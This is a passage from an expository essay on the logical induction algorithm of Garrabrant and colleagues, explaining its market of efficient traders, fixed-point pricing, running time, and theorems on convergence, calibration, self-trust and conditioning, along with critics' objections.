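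A trader can exploit a market without the guaranteed profit that a Dutch book provides. Suppose A is undecidable and its price starts at 50 cents and halves each day. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than $1 in total. Because A is undecidable, worlds where it is false always remain possible, and in those worlds the trader eventually loses almost a dollar. In worlds where A is true, its profit grows by nearly a dollar a day. The trader never has a sure profit, but it still exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot price A this way.

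In another respect the criterion is more lenient than the Dutch book argument. It forbids only unlimited gains, so a logical inductor may offer a sure profit on any particular day. It could price "1+1=2" at 50 cents for its first thousand days and lose $500 to the trader described above, as long as it eventually corrects the price.

### Why only efficient traders count

The other relaxation is that only efficiently computable traders count, meaning those whose formula for day n can be computed in a number of steps polynomial in n. Hacking and Eells had both called for a weaker test because only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every possible bookmaker. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued that philosophers need computational complexity theory to deal with such problems. Garrabrant and colleagues credit all three and combine their ideas by limiting the bookmaker's computing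 time.

Traders' running time must be limited in some way if the market is to be computable. For any computable market over PA, let Qₙ be the sentence "the market's price for this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A trader without a time limit can run the market's program in advance to find the price, and therefore whether Qₙ is true. If the price will be below 50 cents, the trader buys one share, which is certain to be worth $1. Otherwise it sells one share, which is certain to be worth nothing. The continuity requirement doesn't prevent this, because the trader calculates the price separately and its order for the day is a fixed number.

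This trader gains at least 50 cents each time. If it waits for the deductive process to confirm one result before it trades again, it never has more than 50 cents at risk. It therefore exploits the market, whatever the market's program is. The same argument shows that no program can compute the prices of a logical inductor over PA in polynomial time, because an efficient trader could then run that program itself. Computing those prices each day takes more work than running any single efficient trader.

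The choice of polynomial time is partly a convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the construction would also work with linear-time traders, though the resulting market would run faster and learn fewer patterns. The choice also matters less than one might expect. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that a polynomial-time logical inductor already contains one that withstands exponential-time traders. The second inductor's prices are the first one's prices on a sequence of days that lie further and further apart.

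### Listing the traders and capping their losses

The algorithm simulates an economy of traders and sets prices that none of them can exploit. It first lists every efficient trader. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs each program with a polynomial that serves as its time limit. A program appears once for each possible polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid order by then, the trader places none. Every pair is therefore an efficient trader, and the list includes every efficient trader.

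Most of these traders are worthless, and some would lose money without limit. When the algorithm pools the traders, these losses could cancel out the profits of a successful one. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Before a copy places an order, the algorithm compares what the order could lose in each world that is still possible with the copy's remaining budget in that world. It then shrinks the whole order until the copy can afford it in all of these worlds.

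For example, suppose a copy with a budget of $5 is already down $3 in some world, and today's order would lose another $4 there. The copy has only $2 left in that world, so it places half the order. The original trader would now be down $7, more than the budget, so this copy stops trading for good from the next day.

A trader that exploits the market can lose only a limited amount. A copy with a budget above that limit never has to shrink an order, so it makes the same trades as the original and also exploits the market.

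### One firm for all the traders

The algorithm then combines the copies into a single trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. On day n, the firm includes the first n traders on the list. It gives the orders from the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b), then adds the weighted orders. For example, the copy of trader 3 with a budget of $2 has a weight of 1/32.

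The weights keep the firm's total losses finite. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so all the copies of trader k together cost the firm at most 1/2ᵏ × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2/2ᵏ dollars. These limits add up to $2 over all traders, so the firm can never lose more than $2 in any possible world.

If some efficient trader exploits the market, one of its copies does too. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and loses at most $2 on everything else, so it also exploits the market. The algorithm therefore only needs to stop the firm. Although the firm contains infinitely many copies, a program can calculate its order. A budget larger than the most a trader could have lost by day n has no effect on that trader, so all of the trader's copies with budgets that large place the same order, and the program can add up their weights in one step.

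### Prices at which the firm cannot gain

The algorithm must then find prices for day n at which the firm's order can earn at most a negligible profit. This would be simple if the firm traded only one sentence. If it bought at some prices and sold at others, then by continuity it would place no order at some price in between. If it bought at every price, it could not profit at a price of $1, and if it sold at every price, it could not profit at a price of $0.

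With many sentences, the firm's order for each one may depend on the prices of all the others, so the algorithm cannot set the prices one at a time. The proof uses a rule that adjusts all the prices at once. The rule adds to each price the number of shares of that sentence the firm would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the firm's orders are, and it turns each list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it therefore leaves at least one list unchanged.

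The adjustment leaves such a list, called a fixed point, unchanged. Any sentence the firm buys at these prices must therefore already be priced at $1, or the adjustment would raise its price. Likewise, any sentence it sells must already be priced at $0. Such trades cannot make a profit in any world.

The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm uses rational prices close enough to it that the firm gains no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The firm's total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is $1. This means the firm does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does, and the market is a logical inductor.

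The same figures limit what an individual trader can earn. The firm gains less than $1 and loses at most $2 on all its other copies, so trader k with budget b earns less than 3 × 2 to the power (k+b). With a budget of $2, the limit is $12,288 for the tenth trader and about 1.5 × 10³¹ dollars for the hundredth. The algorithm guarantees that every efficient strategy eventually stops making money, but a mistake in its prices may be very expensive before then.

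The price-setting step uses only the firm's formula and the earlier prices, not the list of theorems. Proofs affect the prices only through the traders, either because a trader's program uses them or because they change which trades a budget allows.

### A market with two sentences

A small example shows these parts working together. Suppose a slow program outputs either 0 or 1 on each input. Let A be "it outputs 0 on input 1" and B be "it outputs 0 on input 2". The market has only two traders, Buyer and Seller. Buyer follows the hypothesis that the program always outputs 0, and buys 1 − p shares of each sentence when its price is p dollars. Seller follows the hypothesis that the program never outputs 0, and sells p shares of each. Seller trades from day 1 and Buyer from day 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, each trader has a single budget of $1, the two have equal weight, and the prices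 are exact fixed points.

| Day | Theorems on the list | Who can trade | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Seller | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | none | Seller and Buyer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | A | Seller and Buyer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | A | Buyer | 1 | 1 |

On day 1, Seller is alone and would sell at any price above 0, so both prices are 0. Buyer joins on day 2. At price p, Buyer orders 1 − p shares of each sentence and Seller sells p, so the combined order is 1 − 2p shares, which is zero only when p is 1/2. Both prices therefore rise to 50 cents before the deductive process has proved anything. Buyer takes half a share of each sentence from Seller, so the market itself gains and loses nothing.

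Buyer has now paid 50 cents in total. It is up 50 cents in the world where A and B are both true, breaks even in the worlds where only one is true, and is down 50 cents in the world where both are false. Seller's gains and losses are the reverse.

On day 3, the deductive process prints A. Neither trader's rule refers to the list of theorems, and both can still afford their orders, so the prices stay at 1/2 and the two make the same trade again. Seller is now down $1 in the world where both sentences are true, which uses up its budget there, so it must stop. Buyer would be down $1 if both sentences were false, but the theorem has ruled out that world. Buyer's worst remaining case is that A is true and B is false, where it breaks even, so it keeps trading.

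On day 4, Buyer is the only trader left and would buy at any price below $1, so both prices rise to $1. The proof of A has raised the price of B, although no proof of B exists. If the process had printed "not A" on day 3, Buyer would have run out of money instead and both prices would have fallen to 0. If it had printed nothing, both traders would have reached their limits. In the full algorithm, copies of them with larger budgets would have kept trading and held the prices at 1/2.

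The two-trader market in this example is not a logical inductor, because a third trader could exploit it. At a price of $1, Buyer places no order for B and so can't lose any more money. If the deductive process later prints "not B", the price of B will stay at $1 forever, and the third trader could sell one worthless share a day for $1. The full algorithm eventually adds this trader to the firm, along with every other efficient rule for spotting a mistake in the prices.

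### Precursors

Garrabrant and colleagues regard their algorithm as a counterpart to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every program that might be generating its observations, gives simpler programs more weight, and combines their predictions. It requires unlimited computation and deals with observations, not unproved mathematics. Logical induction also combines every method in a very large class, but its traders need not predict anything. A trader that compares the prices of A and "not not A" contributes to the prices without estimating how likely A is, whereas each program in Solomonoff's mixture has to predict the entire sequence of observations.

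Markets had also been used as learning algorithms before. In 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock studied prediction markets in which participants bet on events and prices improve as money passes to the better forecasters. "Logical Induction" (2016) describes its approach as an extension of that idea to all the sentences of a formal language.

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer used the pricing argument earlier, in defensive forecasting, which they introduced in 2005. Each day a forecaster announces a probability for an event such as rain, and an opponent places a bet that depends continuously on the forecast. The forecaster can always find a probability at which the opponent's bet cannot make money. The logical induction algorithm does the same for many sentences at once, against an opponent that combines all the efficient traders.

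### Running time

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but provides no way to find it, and applying the adjustment rule repeatedly may not lead there. On day 2 of the example, the rule changes a price p into 1 − p, so a price that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 and never approaches the fixed point, 1/2.

The algorithm uses brute force instead. It goes through all finite lists of rational prices one by one. For each list, it calculates the firm's order and tries every combination of true and false for the sentences being traded. It accepts the first list on which the firm gains no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars under every combination. Each test takes finitely many steps. The search must end because the firm gains nothing at the fixed point, so by continuity it gains no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars at any prices close enough to that point, and some of those prices are rational.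 The market is therefore computable.

This search takes an enormous amount of computation. Suppose the firm trades only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents are precise enough. Each sentence has 101 possible prices, so there are about 10⁴⁰ price lists, with about a million combinations of true and false to test for each list. A computer that ran 10¹⁸ tests per second could need tens of billions of times the age of the universe to run them all. In the actual algorithm, the firm trades more sentences as the days go by, and the limit gets stricter each day.

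The list of traders causes a separate delay. If it orders programs by length, a trader whose program is 100 bits long may be around number 10³⁰. The firm does not include that trader until about day 10³⁰, and then gives it a weight of about (1/2) to the power 10³⁰. A useful strategy with a fairly short program would therefore have almost no influence on prices for an extremely long time.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a formula for the algorithm's running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers. They call the running time "abysmal" and present the algorithm as a theoretical ideal. For practical use, they suggested limiting the subject, choosing a small collection of very fast traders, and finding approximately stable prices with standard numerical methods such as gradient descent. As of 2016, they had not tested whether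 such a market would learn logical patterns well.

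## What logical inductors are proved to learn, and what the proofs leave out

If an efficient program can find a pattern in mathematics that a logical inductor's prices don't reflect, a trader can use that program to make money for as long as the prices stay wrong. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices must eventually follow the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues use this argument to prove a long series of theorems. They collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. They designed their market to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten others follow.

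Below, Pₙ(A) is the price in dollars of A on day n, and the market is a logical inductor over PA. The theorems assume that PA is consistent.

### Prices converge

For every sentence A, the price Pₙ(A) approaches a limit, P∞(A), as n grows. To prove this, suppose the price of some A has no limit. Then it must fall below one value, say 40 cents, and rise above a higher one, say 60 cents, infinitely often. A trader could buy a share whenever the price is below 40 cents and sell it once the price is above 60 cents. It would gain at least 20 cents each time, and because it has sold the share, the gain doesn't depend on whether A is true.

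This trader breaks the continuity rule because its order jumps at 40 cents, but a trader that changes its order gradually can replace it. The new trader holds h shares, where h is between 0 and 1. At 40 cents or less, it buys 1 − h shares. As the price rises from 40 to 45 cents, the amount it buys shrinks steadily to zero. Between 55 and 60 cents it sells a growing fraction of its holding, and at 60 cents or more it sells everything. Each day's formula for h adds a few steps to the previous day's formula, so the trader is efficient.

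The trader pays at most 45 cents a share and receives at least 55. If it has sold s shares and still holds h, it has bought s + h, so its cash is at least 0.55s − 0.45(s + h) = 0.10s − 0.45h. Since h is at most 1, its net worth never falls below −45 cents, even in worlds where A is false. Each swing from below 40 cents to above 60 makes it sell at least one more share. If the swings never stopped, its gains would have no limit and it would exploit the market. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price must converge.

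The theorem holds for any order in which a deductive process prints its theorems. By contrast, if a reasoner conditions on theorems as they appear, a troll who chooses the order can keep its probabilities swinging forever. The traders described below change their trades abruptly at certain prices, and the full proofs replace them with versions that change gradually.

### The limit is coherent

The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Gaifman had shown that three conditions are enough for this:

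- if PA proves A, then P∞(A) = 1;
- if PA refutes A, then P∞(A) = 0;
- if PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P∞(A or B) = P∞(A) + P∞(B).

A trader like the one that bought "1+1=2" every day enforces the first condition, and one that sells refutable sentences enforces the second. For the third, suppose the prices of A and B each settle at 30 cents and the price of "A or B" settles at 70. Once the deductive process has ruled out the worlds where both A and B are true, a trader can buy A and B for 60 cents and sell "A or B" for 70. The payouts cancel in every remaining world, so the trader keeps 10 cents a day.

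Demski's approximation of 2012 already had coherent limits. A much cruder program, which gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof and 1 afterwards, also has them, at least for theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of their market is in the probabilities it gives sentences before they are proved.

### Believing theorems before their proofs

Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be a list of theorems, and suppose that a program can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n. Then Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are.

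For example, take a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although PA cannot prove that it always does. Let Aₙ say that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. PA can prove each Aₙ by running the program, but the run may take so long that the proof appears only on day 2ⁿ. Aₙ is easy to write down, so the theorem applies, and for large enough n the market prices Aₙ close to $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

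The trader that enforces this waits until some Aₙ costs less than 95 cents on day n and buys one share. When the sentence is proved, the trader makes at least 5 cents and starts again. It never risks more than a dollar, so if such prices kept appearing, it would exploit the market. Matching the nth sentence to day n is arbitrary. A list of every second theorem is also easy to write, so the market eventually learns to price two new theorems a day near a dollar, or n² theorems by day n.

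One consequence concerns PA's own consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let Aₙ be the statement that no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols. If PA is consistent, a finite search confirms each Aₙ, so every Aₙ is a theorem. The price of Aₙ on day n therefore approaches $1 as n grows.

Prices also come to reflect relations between sentences whose truth the market cannot yet determine. Suppose that each day brings seven new sentences, and PA proves that exactly three of each seven are true. Even if the market cannot yet identify the three, the seven prices on that day will add up to nearly $3. If they kept adding up to $3.20, a trader could sell one share of each sentence and gain 20 cents when the proofs arrived.

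### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events to which she gives a probability of 80% happen. The calibration theorem for logical inductors covers any efficiently listed sequence of decidable sentences, where the nth sentence is priced on day n. If infinitely many of these prices lie between a and b, and the fraction of the corresponding sentences that are true converges, then it converges to a number between a and b.

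If sentences priced near 80 cents turned out true only 60% of the time, a trader that sold shares in them would receive about 80 cents per share and pay out 60 on average. It would have to keep its bets small while earlier ones were unsettled, but its profits would grow without limit over time.

The condition that the fraction converges matters because some sequences do not meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all sentences in a cluster state that the same very remote digit of pi is even. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next cluster, of 10,000, is false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are true. For such sequences, the theorem guarantees only that the fraction keeps returning arbitrarily close to the range from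 a to b.

Calibration alone is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80%" predictions come true too rarely can hide this by giving 80% to a few things she is sure of. A stronger theorem excludes this by checking the sentences picked out by any efficient rule, which may use the prices. If the average error over an infinite selection converges, it converges to zero. For the clusters, it does converge to zero if the rule leaves enough time between its choices for an efficient program to find out whether the earlier sentences are true.

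### Digits that look random

The market also learns to give a remote digit of pi a one-in-ten chance of being a 7, provided that the digits look random. To state this as a theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues need to say what it means for a fixed sequence to look random. Let wᵢ be a weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient rule gives to the ith sentence, possibly after looking at the prices, and let the weights have an infinite sum. Let tᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule,

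(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

Under the theorem, Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches p if no efficient rule can pick out a group of sentences that are true more often or less often than the rest.

In the paper's example, Aₙ is the sentence that a certain digit of pi is a 7. The digit's position grows so fast with n that at n = 4 it is already too large a number to write out. Suppose these sentences are pseudorandom with frequency 10% and the market priced them below 8 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy whenever the price was below 8 cents. Its purchases would be selected by an efficient rule, so 10% of them would be true, and it would gain at least 2 cents a share on average. The same reasoning, with sales in place of purchases, rules out prices that stay too high.

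The result is conditional, because nobody has proved that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense. If an efficient rule could predict some of them, the market's prices would have to reflect those predictions. The price of each Aₙ stays near 10 cents only temporarily, and goes to $1 or $0 once the deductive process settles the digit.

### Undecidable sentences and prediction

If PA neither proves nor refutes A, then P∞(A) is strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses a trader that starts with a dollar and buys one share of A when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. It can never lose more than its dollar. But if the price went to zero, it would buy ever more shares, and because A remains true in some possible worlds, its possible profit would grow without limit. The definition of a logical inductor excludes this, so the limiting price cannot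 be 0. The same argument for "not A" shows that it cannot be 1. The market therefore never becomes certain that PA is consistent, although it comes to expect no contradiction in proofs of any length f(n).

If Peano arithmetic (PA) does not refute a sentence A, then the inductor's limiting probability for A, P∞(A), is at least C × 2^(−k), where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints A, and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences.

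The same idea lets the limiting prices predict observations. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, each standing for one observed bit. PA's axioms don't constrain these symbols. For a string x of bits, P∞(x) is the limiting price of the sentence that the observations begin with x. The universal semimeasure M, which underlies Solomonoff's theory of prediction, also assigns a number to each string. M(x) is the probability that a universal computer, running a program generated by coin tosses, prints an output that begins with x. M is only a semimeasure because the computer may print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ dominates M, meaning that P∞(x) > C × M(x) for some positive constant C and every string x.

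A trader can enforce this by buying strings that are priced far too low. A program can compute ever better lower bounds on M(x). For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, the trader buys 2ᵏ shares of any string x whose price is below its current lower bound on M(x) divided by 4ᵏ. It skips x if it already holds x, a prefix of x or an extension of x for that k. The strings it holds for each k therefore exclude one another, so their M values add up to at most 1. This means the trader spends at most 2ᵏ/4ᵏ dollars for each k and at most $1 in total. If no constant C worked, it would find a cheap enough string for every k, and its possible gains would have no limit.

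Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the observations. Then M gives every initial part of them a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If C is 2⁻⁵⁰, P∞ gives every initial part a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰. This probability is the product of P∞'s predictions for each bit so far, so it at least halves whenever P∞ gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less. That can happen at most 1,050 times, and after the last time P∞ always favours the correct bit.

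M does not dominate P∞ in turn, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of complete and consistent extensions of PA and M does not. However, no program can compute P∞. The figure of 1,050 applies to the limiting prices, not to predictions made from the prices on a particular day.

### Beliefs about its own prices

A program computes the market's prices, so "the price of A on day 100 is between 40 and 60 cents" is a claim about a computation, and PA eventually proves or refutes it. The market therefore prices such claims too, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that these prices become accurate. On late enough days, if that day's price of A is well inside the range, the claim that it is inside has a price close to $1, and if it is well outside, the claim's price is close to zero.

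An efficient trader cannot recompute the market's prices, but its order can depend directly on today's price of A. If that price is 50 cents and the claim that it lies between 40 and 60 cents is cheap, the trader buys the claim and waits for PA to prove it. This no longer works when A's price is near 40 or 60 cents, because a continuous order cannot switch from buying to selling exactly at the edge of the range. The claim's price can therefore stay well away from both 0 and 1 in those cases.

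A logical inductor avoids the liar paradox because it can predict its own prices closely but not exactly. An example is the sentence, for each day n, "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A reasoner who knew her own probabilities exactly would face a contradiction, since she would know the sentence was true if she gave it a low probability and false if she gave it a high one. In a logical inductor, the price on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If it were below 45 cents or above 55 infinitely often, a continuous trader could profit by buying or selling. But at 49.9999 cents, where the sentence is true, the trader's order would be almost zero. The inductor can therefore predict that the price is about 50 cents, but not which side of 50 cents it is on.

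The self-trust theorem deals with prices on later days. Roughly, the market's current probability for A, conditional on the price of A being above 80 cents on a certain later day, is at least about 80%. A trader can again profit from violations. Let F be the statement that the price of A will be above 80 cents that day, and suppose that F costs 60 cents today while "A and F" costs only 40.

| | "A and F" | F | Cash |
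|---|---|---|---|
| Today | buy 1 share for 40 cents | sell 0.8 shares for 48 cents | +8 cents |
| Later, if F is false | worth nothing | nothing to pay | 0 |
| Later, if F is true | now equivalent to a share of A, sold for over 80 cents | pay 80 cents | above 0 |

The trader gains at least 8 cents in either case, whether or not A is true. The market's trust therefore arises because a trader can buy at today's prices and sell at tomorrow's. This trust is again approximate, because the trader's response must vary gradually with the later price, and the market may take a long time to acquire it.

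### No bound on the waiting time

All these results describe what happens in the limit or for large enough n. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may take a very long time and that the bounds are poor. No program can compute a useful bound on how long each price takes to approach its limit. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence, a day after which the price stays within 25 cents of its limit. We could run the market until that day and check the price, which would be at least 75 cents for a theorem and at most 25 cents for a refutable sentence. This would give us a program that separates theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible for the same reason that no coherent prior is computable.

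The criterion also doesn't constrain prices over any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. In their example, every price on day 23 is set to zero, but the same could be done on each of the first 10¹⁰⁰ days. A trader that exploited the altered market could also exploit the original by skipping those days and storing the altered prices in its program. Knowing that a market is a logical inductor therefore doesn't let anyone infer its prices on any day within their lifetime.

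Critics object that although the market nearly learns each pattern by some day, there is no day by which it has nearly learned them all. At any time, only finitely many of the infinitely many traders have joined the firm. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after the first 10¹⁰⁰, nobody would ever notice a difference in the prices, yet the market would no longer satisfy the criterion. Similarly, testing every fraction in an arbitrary order eventually comes as close as one likes to the solution of an equation, but that guarantee is no reason to use the method.

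One reply is that much of theoretical computer science and statistics begins with results of this kind. On this view, the theorems show that a single computable process can have all these properties, which was not obvious. Faster methods may follow for narrower problems. Some patterns must also take longer to learn than others, because no reasoner, Bayesian or otherwise, can distinguish two hypotheses before their predictions first differ.

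Defenders also argue that it is unreasonable to require a common deadline after which every trader's further gains are small. Suppose that exactly one of a thousand sentences is true, and the market has no basis for pricing any of them above the others. Each then sells for about a tenth of a cent. Some efficient trader has the true sentence written into its program and can turn $1 into $1,000 by buying it. New traders of this sort will always exist, so there can be no such deadline.

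A more constructive reply is to limit how much a trader can win instead of when it wins, and the algorithm already does this. If the trader that buys underpriced theorems is tenth on the list and can lose at most $1, it can never gain more than 3 × 2¹¹, or $6,144. If it gains at least 5 cents per purchase, it can complete at most 122,880 purchases. Similar bounds on a forecaster's mistakes are standard in online learning theory. This bound doesn't count mispriced theorems that appear while the trader is waiting for a proof, and it doubles with each place further down the list.

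A trader's position on the list thus decides whether the bound is useful. Putting traders with short programs first would favour simple patterns, as Solomonoff's theory does. But the quality of the market would then depend on the ordering, which the criterion does not specify. The critics seem right that satisfying the criterion is not in itself evidence that a market will perform well in practice, though their demand for a uniform deadline cannot be met.

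### Single questions

Most of the theorems are about long lists of similar sentences. For a single conjecture, they establish that the price converges, and what its limit is if PA proves or disproves the conjecture, but not what the price should be today. Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper by asking how much Zhang's bound on prime gaps should raise our confidence that there are infinitely many twin primes. None of their theorems gives a number, and a market whose prices didn't respond to the bound for a million years could still be a logical inductor.

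The limitation matters for a use that Levine (2026) suggests in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. He considers two programs that can read each other's code and must each decide whether to cooperate. Each program could search for a proof that the other will cooperate, but the search may run out of time. A program facing an unfamiliar opponent might instead rely on a degree of confidence that the opponent will cooperate. Levine presents logical induction as one way to form that confidence, and describes it as a mathematically precise method for an agent with limited computation to update its confidence while proofs are still coming in.

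The definition is precise, but it guarantees little about a program that meets one opponent once. The theorems on calibration and pseudorandom sequences constrain the program's prices only in the long run, over an endless series of opponents whose code is easy to list, so they allow any price for a single opponent.

### Undecidable sentences have no correct price

Different logical inductors over PA can converge to different prices for the same undecidable sentence, and a small change to the algorithm is enough to choose the limit. For example, if A is undecidable, one can add to the trading firm a trader that buys 0.7 − p shares of A whenever the price is p, so that it buys below 0.7 and sells above.

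If A had a 70% chance of being true, the extra trader's expected gain each day would be (0.7 − p)², which is never negative. The algorithm keeps the whole firm's gains below $1, and the other traders lose at most $2, so the extra trader gains less than $3 in every possible world. Because its expected gain at those odds is never negative, it must lose less than $7 in worlds where A is false and less than $1.29 in worlds where A is true. Since its losses are limited, the firm still protects the market against every efficient trader, and the market is still a logical inductor.

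Suppose the price of A settled at 60 cents. The extra trader would buy about a tenth of a share each day, and in worlds where A is true it would gain about 4 cents a day forever, which contradicts the $3 limit. If the price settled above 70 cents, the trader would make unlimited gains in worlds where A is false. The price must therefore converge to 70 cents. The same construction works for any other price strictly between $0 and $1.

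If everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, PA can neither prove nor disprove the sentence "PA is consistent". One logical inductor can therefore converge to a probability of 1% for that sentence, and another to 99%. Both will still learn, for every computable f, to expect no contradiction in proofs of f(n) symbols. These confirmed instances need not push the probability of the general claim towards 1. Gaifman's condition would require that, but no coherent prior that a program can approximate satisfies the condition.

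## How a logical inductor's changes of belief differ from conditioning

A Bayesian changes her beliefs only when she learns something, and she does so by conditioning. Her prior therefore settles in advance how she will respond to anything she might learn. A logical inductor has no such prior. Each day its algorithm calculates new prices from the traders' orders. Yesterday's prices affect the new ones only because traders can look them up and because past trades have used up part of some budgets.

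### What moves a price

In the small market with two sentences, the price of A rose from 0 to 50 cents on day 2, when the only change was that a second trader joined. It stayed at 50 cents on day 3, when the theorem prover printed A. A Bayesian would have kept her beliefs on day 2 and become certain of A on day 3.

A Bayesian who assigns A a probability of 0 can never raise it by conditioning, whatever the new evidence, because P(A and E) is then 0 for every E. A logical inductor can raise a probability from 0. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it may become completely certain of something without proof, but that it always corrects such errors eventually.

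In the full algorithm, new traders join every day, and those already in the market have more time to compute. Prices therefore respond to longer thought as well as to new proofs, as Good wanted his "dynamic" probabilities to do. Garber objected that Good had left open how a reasoner should adjust her probabilities. The algorithm specifies an adjustment by moving to prices at which the trading firm can gain almost nothing. But many price lists may meet this condition on a given day, and the algorithm takes the first one it finds, so part of the adjustment is arbitrary.

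Conditioning also preserves coherence, so beliefs that obey the laws of probability beforehand still obey them afterwards. A logical inductor's prices may break those laws on any given day. The prices obey them in the limit, and before that they come close for relations that an efficient program can list, such as "exactly three of these seven sentences are true". Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every efficiently listed series of linear inequalities between truth values whose coefficients stay within a fixed bound. The coefficients may vary continuously with the market's prices.

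### From one day to the next

The new prices also need not match those from conditioning on the new theorems. Suppose the small market had priced "A and B" at 25 cents on day 2, when A and B each cost 50 cents. Conditioning on A would then give B a probability of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so its price would stay at 50 cents. B's price instead rose to $1 after A was proved, because Seller had run out of money.

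A trader that could predict this would have bought one share of "A and B" for 25 cents on day 2 and sold half a share of A for the same amount. On day 4 it would owe 50 cents on A, but it could sell its share of "A and B", now equivalent to a share of B, for $1. If an efficient program could keep predicting such mismatches, trades like this would exploit the market. Efficient traders therefore cannot keep predicting how a logical inductor will depart from conditioning, though unpredictable departures may continue.

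A Bayesian's present belief is the average of the beliefs she might hold after an observation, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she sees a 30% chance that tomorrow's evidence will raise her confidence in a claim to 90%, and a 70% chance that the evidence will lower it to 40%. Her confidence today must be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 55%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove an approximate version of this rule for any efficiently listed sequence of sentences. The gap on day n between the nth sentence's price and the market's expectation of its price on a chosen later day shrinks to zero as n grows. They calculate that expectation from the prices of claims such as "the later price will be above 10 cents" and "the later price will be above 20 cents", spacing these thresholds more closely each day.

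The rule restricts the average change in belief, but not what causes the change. A Bayesian expects her beliefs to change because she will observe something. A logical inductor's later price may differ because of a new proof, more computation, or both.

### Conditional prices

Conditional probabilities still make sense within a single day's price list. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of A given B on day n as

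Pₙ(A | B) = Pₙ(A and B) / Pₙ(B),

with a cap at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be badly incoherent. In their example, "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs only 1 cent, so the uncapped ratio would be 1,200%. They also set the conditional price to 1 when B has a price of zero.

If P₁, P₂, P₃, … is a logical inductor over PA, and PA does not refute the sentence B, then the conditional prices P₁(· | B), P₂(· | B), P₃(· | B), … form a logical inductor over PA with B added as an axiom. This holds even though they are ratios of these unreliable numbers. The paper calls this result closure under conditioning.

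The conditional bet, an old device in betting theory, explains why this should be true. Suppose B costs 50 cents and "A and B" costs 20 cents, so the conditional price of A is 40 cents. In the original market, a trader can buy one share of "A and B" for 20 cents and sell 0.4 shares of B for 20 cents, at no net cost.

| | Share of "A and B" | Debt on 0.4 shares of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both true | $1 | 40 cents | +60 cents |
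| B is true and A is false | 0 | 40 cents | −40 cents |
| B is false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trader gains or loses exactly what it would by buying A for 40 cents if B is true, and nothing if B is false. A trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original market by placing all its orders in this form. It has to divide by the price of B, but that price eventually stays above some positive number because PA does not refute B.

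The theorem also covers infinite lists of new axioms. Let B₁, B₂, B₃, … be an efficiently computable list of sentences that are together consistent with PA. Conditioning the prices of each day n on the first n sentences gives a logical inductor over PA with the whole list added.

The probability that all the sentences in an infinite list are true could be zero. If each axiom of set theory had an independent probability of one half, the first 20 would have a joint probability of about one in a million, and the whole infinite list would have a joint probability of zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor avoids this for any computable list of sentences that is consistent with PA. The limiting probability that the first n sentences are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n becomes.

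One can therefore turn a logical inductor over pure logic into one over PA by conditioning it on more and more axioms of PA. The same method fails for the universal semimeasure. If its bits stand for the truth values of sentences, the probability it gives the first n axioms of PA shrinks to zero as n grows, and its conditional probabilities may behave badly.

### How much of Bayes' rule survives

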